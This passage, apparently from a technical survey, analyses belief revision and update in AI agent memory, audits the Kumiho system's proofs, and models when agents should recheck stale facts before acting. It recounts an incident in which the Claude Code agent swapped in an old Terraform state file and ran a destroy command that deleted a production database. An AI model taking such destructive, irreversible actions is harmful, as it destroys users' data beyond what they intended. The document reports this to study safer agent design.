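The remaining option is to give up preservation, as update does. Gösta Grahne combined update with the Ramsey test in 1991. In a passage that Rodrigues quotes, Grahne explains that the agent must "make the change come true in all of our candidate worlds". Suppose the agent had ruled out only server C, then learns that a job may have moved the data and that it is now on B or C. If the data was on A, the job could have moved it to either server, so the agent can't rule out C and never accepts the conditional in step 1.

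The Ramsey test is safe for update because whether a conditional is true in a possible world doesn't depend on which other worlds the agent considers possible. "If X, then Y" is true in a world when Y holds in all the closest worlds where X holds. When the agent learns more, it rules out some worlds, but this can't make the conditional false in those that remain.

An agent can store a rule about how the world responds to a change, such as "If A fails, traffic goes to B", alongside its other beliefs. A rule about how the agent would correct itself, such as "If we were wrong about A, the data must be on B", may no longer be right after the agent learns something else, so the agent should work it out again when needed or store the reasons for it.

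### Sequences of corrections

R1 to R6 barely constrain what happens when a second correction follows the first. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates for this case in the 1990s. In the table, Ψ is the agent's belief state, μ the earlier news and β the later news.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If β implies μ, then (Ψ ∗ μ) ∗ β ≡ Ψ ∗ β | Later news that implies the earlier news makes it redundant. |
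| C2 | If β implies ¬μ, then (Ψ ∗ μ) ∗ β ≡ Ψ ∗ β | Later news that contradicts the earlier news cancels its effect. |
| C3 | If Ψ ∗ β implies μ, so does (Ψ ∗ μ) ∗ β | If β alone would make the agent believe μ, the agent still believes μ after hearing μ and then β. |
| C4 | If Ψ ∗ β doesn't imply ¬μ, neither does (Ψ ∗ μ) ∗ β | If β alone wouldn't make the agent reject μ, hearing μ first doesn't change that. |

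Revising by μ must not change the ranking among worlds where μ is true or among worlds where μ is false. It also must not lower the rank of a world where μ is true relative to one where μ is false.

Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann showed in 1994 that C2 is incompatible with the AGM postulates if the result of a revision depends only on the belief set and the news, as R4 requires. The three-server example also proves this. One agent believes that the data is on A or B, and another that it is on A or C. Both hear that it is on A, so they believe the same things. Then both hear that it isn't on A. C2 makes the earlier report irrelevant, so one agent should conclude that the data is on B and the other that it is on C. But R4 requires them to reach the same conclusion, because their beliefs were equivalent.

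Darwiche and Pearl repaired this in 1997 by making revision operate on belief states. The two agents can now have the same beliefs but different rankings, with one ranking B next and the other ranking C next. As a result, a list of current beliefs no longer determines how an agent will respond to new information. If a memory overwrites "not on C" with "on A", or if a developer copies only the current entries into a new agent, the information needed to satisfy C2 is lost.

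C2 also has a questionable consequence. Suppose an agent believes that neither A nor B holds live data. An engineer tells it that both do, and a colleague then finds that A doesn't. Because the colleague's report contradicts "both do", C2 requires the agent to discard the engineer's whole message. The agent goes back to believing that B holds no live data, although nobody disputed what the engineer said about B. If the engineer had sent one message about B and then another about A, an agent using Dalal's distances would have dropped only the message about A. A memory system that follows C2 should therefore split compound reports into separate claims before storing them.

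The same rule would be wrong for update. If one job loads live data onto servers A and B and another then wipes A, B still has the live data.

An agent that satisfies C1 to C4 can still forget too much. In an example that Jin and Thielscher retell, observers see a strange animal that looks like a bird, see that it is red when it comes closer, and then learn from an expert that it isn't a bird. *Natural revision*, which changes the ranking as little as possible, satisfies all four postulates but makes the observers give up the belief that the animal is red. Their *independence* postulate rules this out. It requires an agent that has heard both pieces of news to believe both if the later one alone wouldn't have made it reject the earlier one. *Lexicographic revision* goes further and keeps the earlier news whenever the later news is logically compatible with it, which suits only an agent that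 fully trusts its sources.

These postulates can also conflict with other reasonable requirements. Rohit Parikh proposed that if an agent's beliefs divide into two topics that share no vocabulary, news about one topic should not change beliefs about the other. Given the AGM postulates, this condition is inconsistent with each of C1 to C4. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2023) observe in *Iteration of Iterated Belief Revision* that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates constrain only a single step of iteration, so a system that satisfies them may still behave oddly over a long series of reports.

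An update operator is defined for every belief set, so the agent can apply it to its own output, which makes sequences of updates look easier. Rodrigues adapts C1 to C4 to the case where an update also changes the agent's rankings. An operator that never changes its rankings satisfies all four adapted postulates, so they don't require the agent to learn anything from the changes it has seen. Only the adapted independence postulate can force a ranking to change.

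In *On the logic of theory change iteration of KM-update*, Fermé and Gonçalves (2023) develop this model and describe two classes of operators for it. One objection to the model is that its belief state has to include an update operator for all possible belief sets, whereas Darwiche and Pearl's includes only one agent's preferences among worlds. In *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update*, Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also consider the original postulates for revision and update too permissive for successive changes. Theorists haven't settled on one set of postulates for iterated update, so a designer who claims to satisfy such postulates needs to specify which ones.

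### When the language is too weak for recovery

All these proofs assume a language in which sentences combine freely through "and", "or" and "not". Many knowledge graphs use a more restricted language. A web ontology defines classes and relations, as in "every database server is a server". Such ontologies are based on *description logics*, which limit how sentences can combine so that a computer can reason with them.

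In 2005 Giorgos Flouris, Dimitris Plexousakis and Grigoris Antoniou showed that many description logics, including those behind the ontology language OWL, allow no operation that satisfies the basic AGM postulates for contraction. The obstacle is the recovery postulate, which requires that giving up a belief and then adding it again restores all the original beliefs.

Recovery fails in a language that can express only "B runs PostgreSQL" and "B runs a database", where the first implies the second. If an agent believes both and has to give up "B runs a database", it must also give up "B runs PostgreSQL", which leaves it with no beliefs. If it later learns that B does run a database, it gets back only that belief, whereas recovery requires both. In classical logic the agent could have kept "if B runs a database, it runs PostgreSQL", just as the reader of the Cleopatra novel kept a hidden conditional,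 but this language can't express that sentence.

The general argument uses three of the basic contraction postulates listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Inclusion requires that the beliefs left after giving up p all come from the old belief set. Success requires that they don't imply p. Recovery requires that they yield all the old beliefs once the agent adds p again. An operation can satisfy all three only in a logic where such a set of beliefs always exists. Classical logic meets this condition, but many description logics don't.

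The designer loses little by giving up recovery, because recovery caused the problem in the Cleopatra example. Relevance, the alternative for belief bases, holds in the PostgreSQL example because each of the two deleted sentences implied on its own that B runs a database. Almeida and Casals also describe work that adapts contraction to ontologies by looking for repairs that lose as little information as possible.

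The theorem of Flouris and colleagues concerns contraction with recovery. Kumiho rejects recovery, so the theorem would not threaten its claims even if it used a description logic. Park instead describes the theorem as a result about revision, and argues at length that Kumiho avoids it by using a simple form of classical logic.

### What exact answers cost

A memory can satisfy every postulate and still take too long to answer. The postulates themselves set a lower limit on how hard it is to answer queries. If an agent with no beliefs learns μ, it ends up believing exactly μ and its consequences, whether it revises or updates. Deciding whether it now believes φ therefore requires deciding whether μ implies φ. In ordinary propositional logic this problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

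Some operators need more computation than this. In 1992, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob worked out how hard it is to decide whether a sentence follows from a revised or updated knowledge base. For Dalal's revision operator, a program must first find the smallest number of facts on which a world that fits the old beliefs and one that fits the new information can differ. It can do this by binary search, checking at each step whether some such pair of worlds differs on at most k facts. With 1,000 facts, the search takes about ten consistency checks, and one more check determines whether the sentence follows, though each check may be slow.

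Winslett's update operator belongs to a complexity class that theorists believe is harder than that of Dalal's operator. To show that the agent does not believe φ, a program has to find an old world and a successor in which φ is false, then show that no other world that fits the news is closer to the old one. The second step alone is co-NP-complete, and the program may have to repeat it for a huge number of candidate successors. Halving reduces the problem for Dalal's operator to a small number of consistency checks, but no known method does this for Winslett's.

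These results concern the worst case. Modern solvers handle many large practical problems quickly, so a designer should also measure how long typical cases take. Guaranteeing speed requires accepting approximate answers or restricting what the memory can express. Kumiho restricts what the memory can express. According to Park, a revision needs only a fixed number of graph operations, because the system never works out what its entries imply.

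### Auditing Kumiho's proofs

Kumiho stores beliefs in *items*, such as "color preference". Each item has a series of *revisions*, which are snapshots that the system never edits. A *tag* such as "current" points to one revision, and the agent's belief base consists of the contents of all tagged revisions. To change an item, Kumiho creates a new revision, links it to the old one with a "supersedes" edge, and moves the tag to the new one. The old revision stays in the graph, so an auditor can find out what the memory held on any earlier date.

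For the proofs, Park represents each belief as a triple of item, field and value, and treats every triple as an *independent atom*, a basic fact that neither implies nor contradicts any other. Park then claims to prove the postulates of success, inclusion, vacuity (the base version of preservation), consistency, extensionality, relevance and core-retainment. The supplementary postulates, R5 and R6 in Katsuno and Mendelzon's version, remain open because Park has not constructed the ranking of beliefs needed to prove them.

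In Park's worked example, the memory holds "warm tones" as a user's color preference and an earth-tone palette that depends on it. The user says, "Actually, I prefer cool tones now", and Kumiho replaces "warm tones" with "cool tones". But the two preferences are different atoms, so in Park's logic they don't contradict each other. Vacuity then requires the memory to keep both:

required: {warm tones, cool tones, earth-tone palette}

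actual: {cool tones, earth-tone palette}

Park's proof of vacuity assumes that Kumiho leaves the tag in place when new information contradicts nothing, but under the definition of revision, the tag always moves. In a second example, a user's favorite color changes from blue to black, and Park explains that vacuity doesn't apply because the two beliefs contradict each other. The proof of consistency, however, assumes that they don't.

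The relevance and core-retainment postulates fail for a different reason. When Kumiho gives up a belief, it removes the tag from the whole snapshot that contains it. If one snapshot records that a service runs on port 8080 and is in Frankfurt, an agent that withdraws the port also loses the location. Both postulates allow this loss only if "Frankfurt" helps some other set of entries imply "port 8080", which is impossible when the entries are independent atoms. Park acknowledges in the proofs that restoring the lost belief wouldn't restore the withdrawn one, but treats storage in the same snapshot as a sufficient connection.

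| Guarantee | Does it hold for Kumiho's standard operations? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success | yes | the new snapshot contains the news |
| Inclusion | yes | a revision adds nothing except the news |
| Vacuity | no | the old value goes even when the news is compatible with it |
| Consistency | yes, but trivially | no set of independent atoms is contradictory |
| Extensionality | yes, but trivially | two atoms are equivalent only if they are identical |
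| Relevance and core-retainment | no, if a snapshot contains several beliefs | unrelated beliefs lose their tag too |

The trivial guarantees offer little protection. If the agent files "port 8000" under one item name and "port 8080" under another, both stay active and the memory still counts as consistent. If two entries together imply a belief that neither contains, Kumiho removes nothing when asked to give up that belief. For example, an administrator's warning not to assume that B is free of live data would have no effect unless that assumption was itself stored in an entry.

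A designer could repair much of this by storing one belief per item, which Park already offers as an option, and adding a rule that each field has only one value. "Warm tones" and "cool tones" would then contradict each other, and withdrawing the port would not change the location. For single stored facts, the repaired postulates would guarantee that changing one cell of a table leaves the others unchanged, which is useful but no more than a spreadsheet guarantees.

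"I prefer cool tones now" reports that the user's taste has changed, so the worked example also calls for update rather than revision. Update doesn't require preservation, so replacing the old preference is reasonable. In a language of independent facts, revision and update lead to the same beliefs about the present. The two servers needed different treatment because the agent believed that exactly one of them held live data, and Kumiho can store such a link between facts only as text that its logic doesn't interpret. The difference between revision and update would still matter for beliefs about the past, but Kumiho's tag history records when the memory held a preference, not when the user had it.

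### What Kumiho's tests measure

Park also ran 49 test scenarios. Each one creates beliefs in a fresh graph, revises them or gives one up, and checks the result against one of the seven postulates. The scenarios include single changes, ten rapid revisions of the same item, chains of dependent items, and easily confused names such as "color" and "colour". Kumiho passed all 49, including every test of vacuity.

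Unlike a proof, which covers every possible input, a test covers only the cases somebody chose. The 49 scenarios aren't a random sample of the changes Kumiho will handle, and even if they were, a perfect score would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. The worked example violates vacuity as Park's own logic defines it, so the vacuity tests must have left out such cases or counted two values of one field as a contradiction.

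The postulates apply to the belief base, but the agent acts on what a search returns. When Park asked the deployed system for the user's favorite color after the change from blue to black, it returned both snapshots and ranked the outdated one first, with a score of 4.70 against 3.27. Kumiho's search is supposed to exclude superseded snapshots, but the filter Park describes checks only whether the whole item has been retired, and both snapshots belonged to the same active item. The agent got the right answer only if it followed an instruction in its prompt to prefer the newer memory.

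Kumiho's benchmark results don't measure its belief revision. On LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether a system connects a remark with something relevant the user said weeks or months earlier, Kumiho scored 93.3%, and the benchmark's developers got a result in the mid-80s when they repeated the test. The best competing result in Park's comparison was 45.7%. An earlier version of Kumiho scored 61.6% on about half of the questions, before Park added descriptions of situations in which each memory might matter, lists of events, and a filter for loosely related results. These features help the agent find memories and are unrelated to the AGM postulates. Park acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether Kumiho's belief revision improves what an agent does.

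The proofs don't show that Kumiho, as Park defines it, offers AGM guarantees, although *Closing the Feedback Loop* treats it as evidence that an agent's memory can offer them. Kumiho's benchmark results are good evidence that its search works well.

### An argument that ordinary databases cannot suffice

In *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, Orogat (2026) argues, in the opposite direction, that no memory whose operations act on single records can be correct, whatever database it uses. Orogat contrasts the four usual operations (create, read, update and delete) with those of *Governed Evolving Memory*, a design that operates on the memory as a whole. The paper requires a memory to meet six conditions.

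| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Query soundness | Queries return the most recent active value as current, and older ones only on request. |
| Transition soundness | Every change follows the stored policies, and no superseded value comes back as current. |
| Dependency consistency | A change to one entry triggers a check of the entries that depend on it. |
| Provenance preservation | Revising or forgetting never destroys the record of where a reachable entry came from. |
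| Bounded active state | The active memory stays below a set size, and archived entries remain recoverable. |
| Retrieval-induced adaptation | Every retrieval makes the retrieved entry less likely to fade. |

The argument against ordinary databases is that reading a record doesn't change it, whereas the last condition requires every retrieval to change the memory. Unless the system tracks which entries the agent has used, it also can't select which ones to let fade. An append-only store doesn't show which of two values is current, and untyped links don't show which entries depend on one that changed.

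Orogat describes these points as "structural claims, not theorems", and they depend heavily on the definitions. The last condition rules out read-only retrieval by definition, because it requires retrieval to change what is stored. A program can meet this condition by reading a record and raising its importance score in a single database transaction, as Orogat's own prototype, MemState, does on an existing graph database. MemStrata also uses ordinary records, comparing those with the same subject and relation to find the current value. The argument therefore shows that the four basic operations need additional rules, which developers can add on top of an existing database. MemState shows that such a design is possible, but Orogat reports no measurements of how well it works.

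Meeting all six conditions also wouldn't ensure that an agent distinguishes mistakes from changes. Each value has one timestamp, and the most recent value counts as current. A memory that dates values by their arrival could therefore let the old log about port 9000 override port 8080 and still meet the definition of query soundness. The rule about retrieval can also preserve errors, because each time the agent uses a false entry, that entry becomes less likely to fade.

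The name given to a result does not reliably indicate its strength. Yadav's "impossibility result" about similarity scores was a measurement, while Ziming Wang proved the guarantee that TOKI repeats its logged verdicts.

### Tests an auditor can run

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a memory always satisfies a postulate, so an auditor can learn a lot from a few well-chosen cases. In each case, the auditor should ask the agent questions and let it search its memory as it normally would, because a correct record doesn't help if the agent retrieves a different one.

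| Tell the agent | Then ask | Right answer | A wrong answer indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of A and B holds live data. An inspection, with nothing changed, finds live data on A. | Does B hold live data? | no | a failure of preservation |
| Exactly one of A and B holds live data. A job then loads live data onto A and leaves B alone. | Does B hold live data? | unknown | revision in place of update |
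| In one message: the service runs on port 8080 and is in Frankfurt. Later: there was no good evidence for the port. | Where is the service? | Frankfurt | a failure of relevance |
| The port is 8000. Correction: it has always been 8080. Second correction: it was never 8080. | What is the port? | 8000 | a failure of C2 |
| The port is 8080. An old log shows that it was 9000 for three days in early March. | What is the port now? | 8080 | confusion between when a fact held and when the agent learned it |

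## When to act on a belief that may be stale

A memory can pass every test and still contain false entries, so an agent also needs a rule for when to act on what it remembers. To decide, the agent has to weigh the likely harm of acting on a false entry against the effort of checking it.

### The value of wiping B

The agent with two servers gave B a 0.3 chance of holding the live data before it received the message "A holds live data". It now considers wiping B. Suppose a wipe gains 1 if B is empty and loses 100 if B holds live data, while leaving B alone gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance that B holds live data, the average value of wiping it is

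(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

| How the agent treats the message | Chance that B holds live data | Average value of wiping B |
|---|---|---|
| As a correction | 0 | 1 |
| As news of a change | 0.3 | −29.3 |

The 0.3 is the earlier result from imaging. Wiping beats leaving B alone only if p is below 1/101, or just under 1%.

Often the agent doesn't know whether a message corrects an old error or reports a change. If it assigns probability q to a change, then p is 0.3q and the average value of wiping B is 1 − 30.3q. Wiping B is therefore worthwhile only if q is below 3.3%, which means the agent must be about 97% sure that nothing has changed. Even if it thinks a correction is four times as likely as a change (q = 20%), wiping B loses about 5 on average.

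### When to check first

The agent could look at B's disk before deciding. Suppose this costs c and always gives the right answer. The agent then wipes B only if it is empty, which is worth 1 − p − c on average. Checking is better than wiping B unchecked when

p × 100 > c

In general, the agent should check when the chance that its belief is false, multiplied by the loss from acting on a false belief, exceeds c, the loss from checking. Checking must also be better than doing nothing, which here requires the wipe's expected gain, 1 − p, to exceed c. If it doesn't, the agent should leave B alone.

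Suppose looking at the disk lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, a twentieth of what a successful wipe gains. The check is then worthwhile if p is above 0.0005, which means q is above about 1 in 600. Doubt about the kind of report therefore justifies the check, even if the agent has no other reason to distrust its memory.

Checking B's disk protects against both mistakes and changes, because whether the wipe is safe depends only on what B holds now. Rereading the original inventory could reveal a copying error, but not a change since the inventory was made.

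The agent also shouldn't use the model's stated confidence in place of p, because that confidence can't reflect a change the model hasn't seen. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small models, each with a confidence score. The state of the system could change after the model had seen it. The models gave 87% of their proposals a score in the top tenth of the scale, and the scores were little better than chance at predicting which actions were safe.

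### A thirty-day-old record

Now suppose the agent's only evidence that B is empty is an inventory entry from thirty days ago. With the rates used earlier, a 2% chance of an error when recorded and a 0.5% chance of a change each day, the chance that the entry was wrong or that B has changed since is

1 − 0.98 × 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.16

This slightly overstates the chance that the entry is false now, because two changes can cancel out. But the expected loss from wiping B without checking is about 16, far more than the 0.05 loss from checking.

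| Evidence that B is empty | Chance that it is wrong | Average value of wiping B |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry, 30 days old | 16% | −15 |
| Inventory entry, made today | 2% | −1 |
| Disk check, 30 days ago | 14% | −13 |
| Disk check, yesterday | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Disk check, just now | 0% | 1 |

Even a new inventory entry doesn't justify a wipe without a disk check, because the entry may have been wrong from the start. A check removes that risk, but the chance that something has changed grows from then on. After about two days, that chance is too high to wipe without checking again.

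A real check can miss live data. If it does so with probability m, wiping B after a clean result is worthwhile only if 100pm is less than 1 − p, so for the thirty-day-old entry the check has to detect live data at least 95% of the time. A quick look at the folder names might not be that reliable.

### Expiry times

The expiry time, after which the agent checks a fact again, should depend on the planned action as well as on how often the fact changes. The table assumes a newly verified fact with a 0.5% chance of changing each day, and a penalty of 0.05 for checking it again.

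| Loss if the fact is wrong | Chance of error that justifies a check | Time until the fact reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10 days |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1 day |
| 100 | 0.05% | 2.4 hours |

A week after its last check, the agent could therefore mention in a summary that B is empty, but it should check again before wiping B.

Existing designs mostly set lifetimes by the kind of fact. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) classifies facts by how they change over time, and gives obligations a half-life of five days and logistical details one of four. Some facts expire with an event instead, so "flight at 6am tomorrow" lapses once the time has passed. *Caching for the Future* (2026) asks a language model to estimate how long each entry will be useful. If that fails, it looks for keywords and assigns these lifetimes:

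| Kind of entry | Typical keywords | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | "today", "session" | 2 hours |
| Task-specific | "ticket", "meeting", "project" | 24 hours |
| Procedural | "how to", "steps" | 10 days |
| Factual | none of these | 45 days |

Keywords are a crude guide to when an entry should expire. "The project began in 2019" would expire after a day, although it can't become outdated. The entry about B would last 45 days, by which time a fifth of such facts would have changed.

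*Springdrift* (2026) gives every fact the same default half-life of 30 days:

confidence now = original confidence × 2^(−age in days / 30)

Using the same one-month half-life for every fact halves an agent's confidence in somebody's birthplace after a month, but reduces its confidence in "API X is down" by only 2% after a day. However, the system keeps the original score and applies the decay only when it reads the fact, so a designer can change the rate later without losing information.

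An agent may also drop an entry because it has gone unused. According to VS Code's documentation, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot deletes facts and preferences from its memory after 28 days without use, though successful validation and use can reset the timer. This keeps the memory small, but an unused fact may still be true.

None of these timers catches an entry that was false from the start. Checking each entry against its source just before use can catch both mistakes and changes. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes such a method. Each memory about a codebase cites the lines of code that support it. Before relying on a memory, the agent reads those lines, and if they contradict the memory, it is encouraged to store a corrected version. GitHub found that this check added no significant delay. When its engineers planted memories that contradicted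 the code, the agents consistently noticed the contradictions.

In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83% when it didn't. That comparison measures the value of the whole memory system, so it doesn't show how much the checks contributed. The method also suits code unusually well because the agent can easily read the current code, whereas it has no comparable file that would show whether a user still lives in Seattle.

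### Actions that cannot be undone

The loss of 100 applies only if nobody can restore B. If the agent copies the disk first, the loss from a mistaken wipe might be only 2, for the work of restoring the data. Wiping is then worthwhile whenever p is below 1/3. Even at p = 0.3, it gains 0.1 on average, before subtracting anything for making the copy.

Without a copy, the agent should require more certainty than the calculation does. Its estimate of p may be wrong, and an error rate of 2% instead of 0.5% turns an average gain of 0.5 into a loss of 1. Also, if the agent waits, it can still wipe B tomorrow, but it can't reverse a wipe. A designer can therefore require a fresh observation before any irreversible action, however low the calculated risk. For agents that share a system, *CoAgent* (2026) similarly distinguishes writes that can be repaired after running in the wrong order from writes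 that can't.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, a developer writing as alexeyondata describes how an outdated assumption led to such a loss in February 2026. The developer used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. The developer had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates. The developer stopped it and asked a coding agent, Claude Code, to delete the duplicates.

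During the cleanup, the developer gave the agent an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the production system. It then ran `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. This would have been safe while the state file listed only the duplicates, but with the older file it deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and all its automatic snapshots.

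The older file described the production system correctly. The agent's plan relied on an assumption about the file's contents that stopped being true when the agent replaced the file. Listing what the command would delete would have revealed the problem. Amazon Web Services restored the database a day later from a snapshot the developer could not see. The developer accepts the blame, and now reviews every Terraform plan by hand and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

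### The gap between checking and acting

A check shows only how things were when the agent looked, and they may change before it acts. Security researchers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. Language models lengthen the gap between the check and the action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent operates a web browser, the model may spend seconds or more deciding what to do with the page it has just seen.

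Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 realistic tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, an early step read something that a later step assumed was unchanged. In their messaging environment, combining the two steps into a single tool call cut the average gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds. Their automatic detector, which saw only the tool descriptions, caught just 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself.

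The gap matters more when the fact changes quickly. If the chance of a change is 0.5% a day, two seconds of thinking before wiping B adds an expected loss of about 0.00001. Waiting twelve hours for a manager's approval adds 0.25, so the agent should check B again before it proceeds. The agent can't rely on an average rate if other programs are working on B at the same time or an attacker can choose when to change it.

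AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a major outage in October 2025 that began when ordinary automation, not an AI agent, acted on an outdated check. Several copies of a program were applying plans for the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Each copy checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One copy ran unusually slowly, and by the time it applied its plan, another copy had installed a much newer one, which the slow copy overwrote. A cleanup process then deleted the old plan because it was out of date, which removed every address for the service in the affected region. Customers had trouble reaching DynamoDB for almost three hours, and problems with other services lasted into the next afternoon.

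The safest solution is to make the condition part of the action, so that the system checks it as it makes the change. Zheng and colleagues tested three such conditions in a real database, using sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation. They introduced other changes just before the agent's write. Some of these changes made the write unsafe, while others, such as a new audit note, were harmless.

| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it | Safe completions, out of all trials |
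|---|---|---|
| nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| the record the agent read has not changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| the facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

All three conditions prevented every unsafe write in the main trials. Checking in one step and writing in another left 45.5% of writes unsafe, the same share as not checking, because the researchers had placed the change between the two steps.

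The last condition covers only the facts that a designer thought to list. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that were not on the list, all five got through. How well the second condition works depends on whether the model or the software around it keeps track of the record's version number. When the model had to supply the number, some models wrote a different one from the one they had seen, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software kept it.

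An agent that wants to clear B should therefore send "wipe B if it holds no live data" as a single command, if the server supports one. The agent then doesn't have to decide whether the message about A corrected an error or reported a change.

### Current facts and outdated plans

Checking that stored facts are current may not be enough, because an agent may be following a plan made from older facts. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives an example in which a customer cancels an order after one agent has written a plan to ship it. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, and still ships the order.

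The PlanFence system stores with each plan the exact versions of the facts it used. Before acting, the agent asks whoever maintains those facts for the current versions. If they differ, it replans once and stops if the new plan also fails. In 30 live runs with five agents, the researchers changed a requirement after the planning stage. An agent that checked only whether its own facts were current followed the outdated plan every time, while PlanFence completed all 30 runs correctly. Like Tether's links between verdicts and their premises, PlanFence works only if the software records every input that matters.

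Chen and colleagues also compared checking before each action with announcing every change to all agents. Checking before an action generates less traffic when

changes per action > (facts to check × cost of a query) / (other agents × cost of an announcement)

Tests over a simulated mobile network ranged from one change for every four actions to sixteen changes per action. PlanFence delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds, while the delay from announcements grew from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds as changes became more frequent. Announcements were faster only at the lowest rates of change.

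Too much checking causes problems besides delay. If a belief has a 1% chance of being false and the loss from acting on it would be 1, a check saves 0.01 on average, so it isn't worth making if it uses up 0.05. A strict rule can also block good actions, as the first two database conditions did, and an agent that keeps asking people for approval may teach them to agree without reading. PlanFence checks only the facts that the plan used. With 128 facts in the shared memory, this took a tenth of the traffic of checking them all.

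### StateWise: correcting a record before acting on it

An agent that blocks a bad action but leaves the false record uncorrected may propose the same action again later. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on 150 coding tasks, of which 125 required an action and 25 required the agent to stop. They changed one stored record per task and kept everything else the same.

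| The record that matters | Tasks handled correctly | Required actions completed | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, with StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

Removing the record made the agent much safer but hardly more useful, because it no longer had the information it needed. An expiry rule that deletes old entries has the same drawback. It is better to keep the entry and mark it as needing a check.

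In one of their examples, a stored record says that a branch of the code is unprotected, so the agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history. StateWise then takes these steps:

1. **Find the records that matter.** It removes or changes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record is guiding the decision.
2. **Check those records.** It reads facts such as the branch's protection directly from the system, and asks the developer about matters of intent.
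3. **Correct the memory.** It replaces the false value and keeps the old one with the evidence against it.
4. **Plan again.** The agent now proposes a request to merge its changes, which StateWise checks separately before allowing it.

Simpler remedies did worse. Asking for approval before each action prevented all unsafe actions, but the agent handled only 36.0% of tasks correctly. Another remedy was to tell the agent to refresh its information. It did so in 105 of 150 tasks, but it handled only 42.0% of the 150 correctly and took unsafe actions in 15.3%. The agent chose what to refresh, and nothing ensured that it chose the record its plan depended on.

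Corrections also lasted across tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared the conversation and workspace between tasks but kept the memory. After a chance to repair the corrupted record in the first task, StateWise completed 92.7% of the later tasks, compared with 1.0% for an agent whose record stayed corrupted.

StateWise did better with a corrupted record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one, so some of its advantage must come from the extra checks and questions rather than from repairing the record. The tests also used one faulty record at a time and simulated developer answers. StateWise labels a record "defective" whether it was wrong from the start or has become outdated. That label is enough to choose the next action, but not to work out which earlier actions need review.

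### What to review afterwards

How many past actions need review depends on whether the agent received a correction or a change report. In the inventory example, suppose the agent relied on the entry for B once a day from 1 March until the news arrived on 20 March. Somebody has to review 19 actions if the entry was wrong from the start, but only 5 if it became wrong when a job loaded the data on 15 March.

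If nobody knows which happened, the review should start with the most recent actions and work backwards, since those need review in either case. An earlier check can show where to stop. If an engineer found B empty on 12 March, the live data must have arrived later, so the review needs to cover at most eight days. This is a good reason to record checks that confirm what the agent already believed.

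A reviewer can reconstruct what the agent believed when it acted if the memory stores both valid time (when a fact was true) and transaction time (when it was recorded), as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. The designer should ask how the false entry got into memory if the agent was wrong, or why the agent didn't notice sooner if the world changed.

After a correction, the review must also include later memories. Some agents keep a running summary and rewrite it after every step, so a false claim can pass from one version to the next. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) followed the claims in one such agent's summaries and found that errors persisted even after the agent had observed evidence against them. This was a single run, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

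Correcting the memory doesn't undo what the agent has done. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, the next model got 50% of the remaining items right, but only 44% when the history was rewritten to hide a wrong value. Adding a note that named the mistake and gave the right value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. The truthful note also made clear that there was still something to fix, which may explain part of its advantage.

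In a second experiment, the researchers stopped an agent just after it had written to a database. They then independently varied whether the history recorded success or failure and whether the database contained the change. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete the whole task.

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |
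| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |

False records of success and false records of failure both did harm. After adding a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs when the history wrongly recorded a failure, compared with 4% when the history correctly recorded a success. The agent should therefore keep its record of past actions accurate and also note what still needs fixing.

A correction can also mislead an agent if it is applied too widely. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) gave agents the history of a failed task, with or without its later repair, and then a related task. In insurance and consulting workflows, agents completed 67% of the new tasks with the repaired history, 23% with the unrepaired one and 42% with no history. In a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, the repaired history didn't help: agents completed 45% with it and 47% with no history.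 In one of these tasks, the user asked for a valuation with mid-year discounting. The agent calculated it but reported the full-year version because a user had approved that method in the earlier task. A stored correction should therefore include the task or project it applies to.

### Showing which memories guide an action

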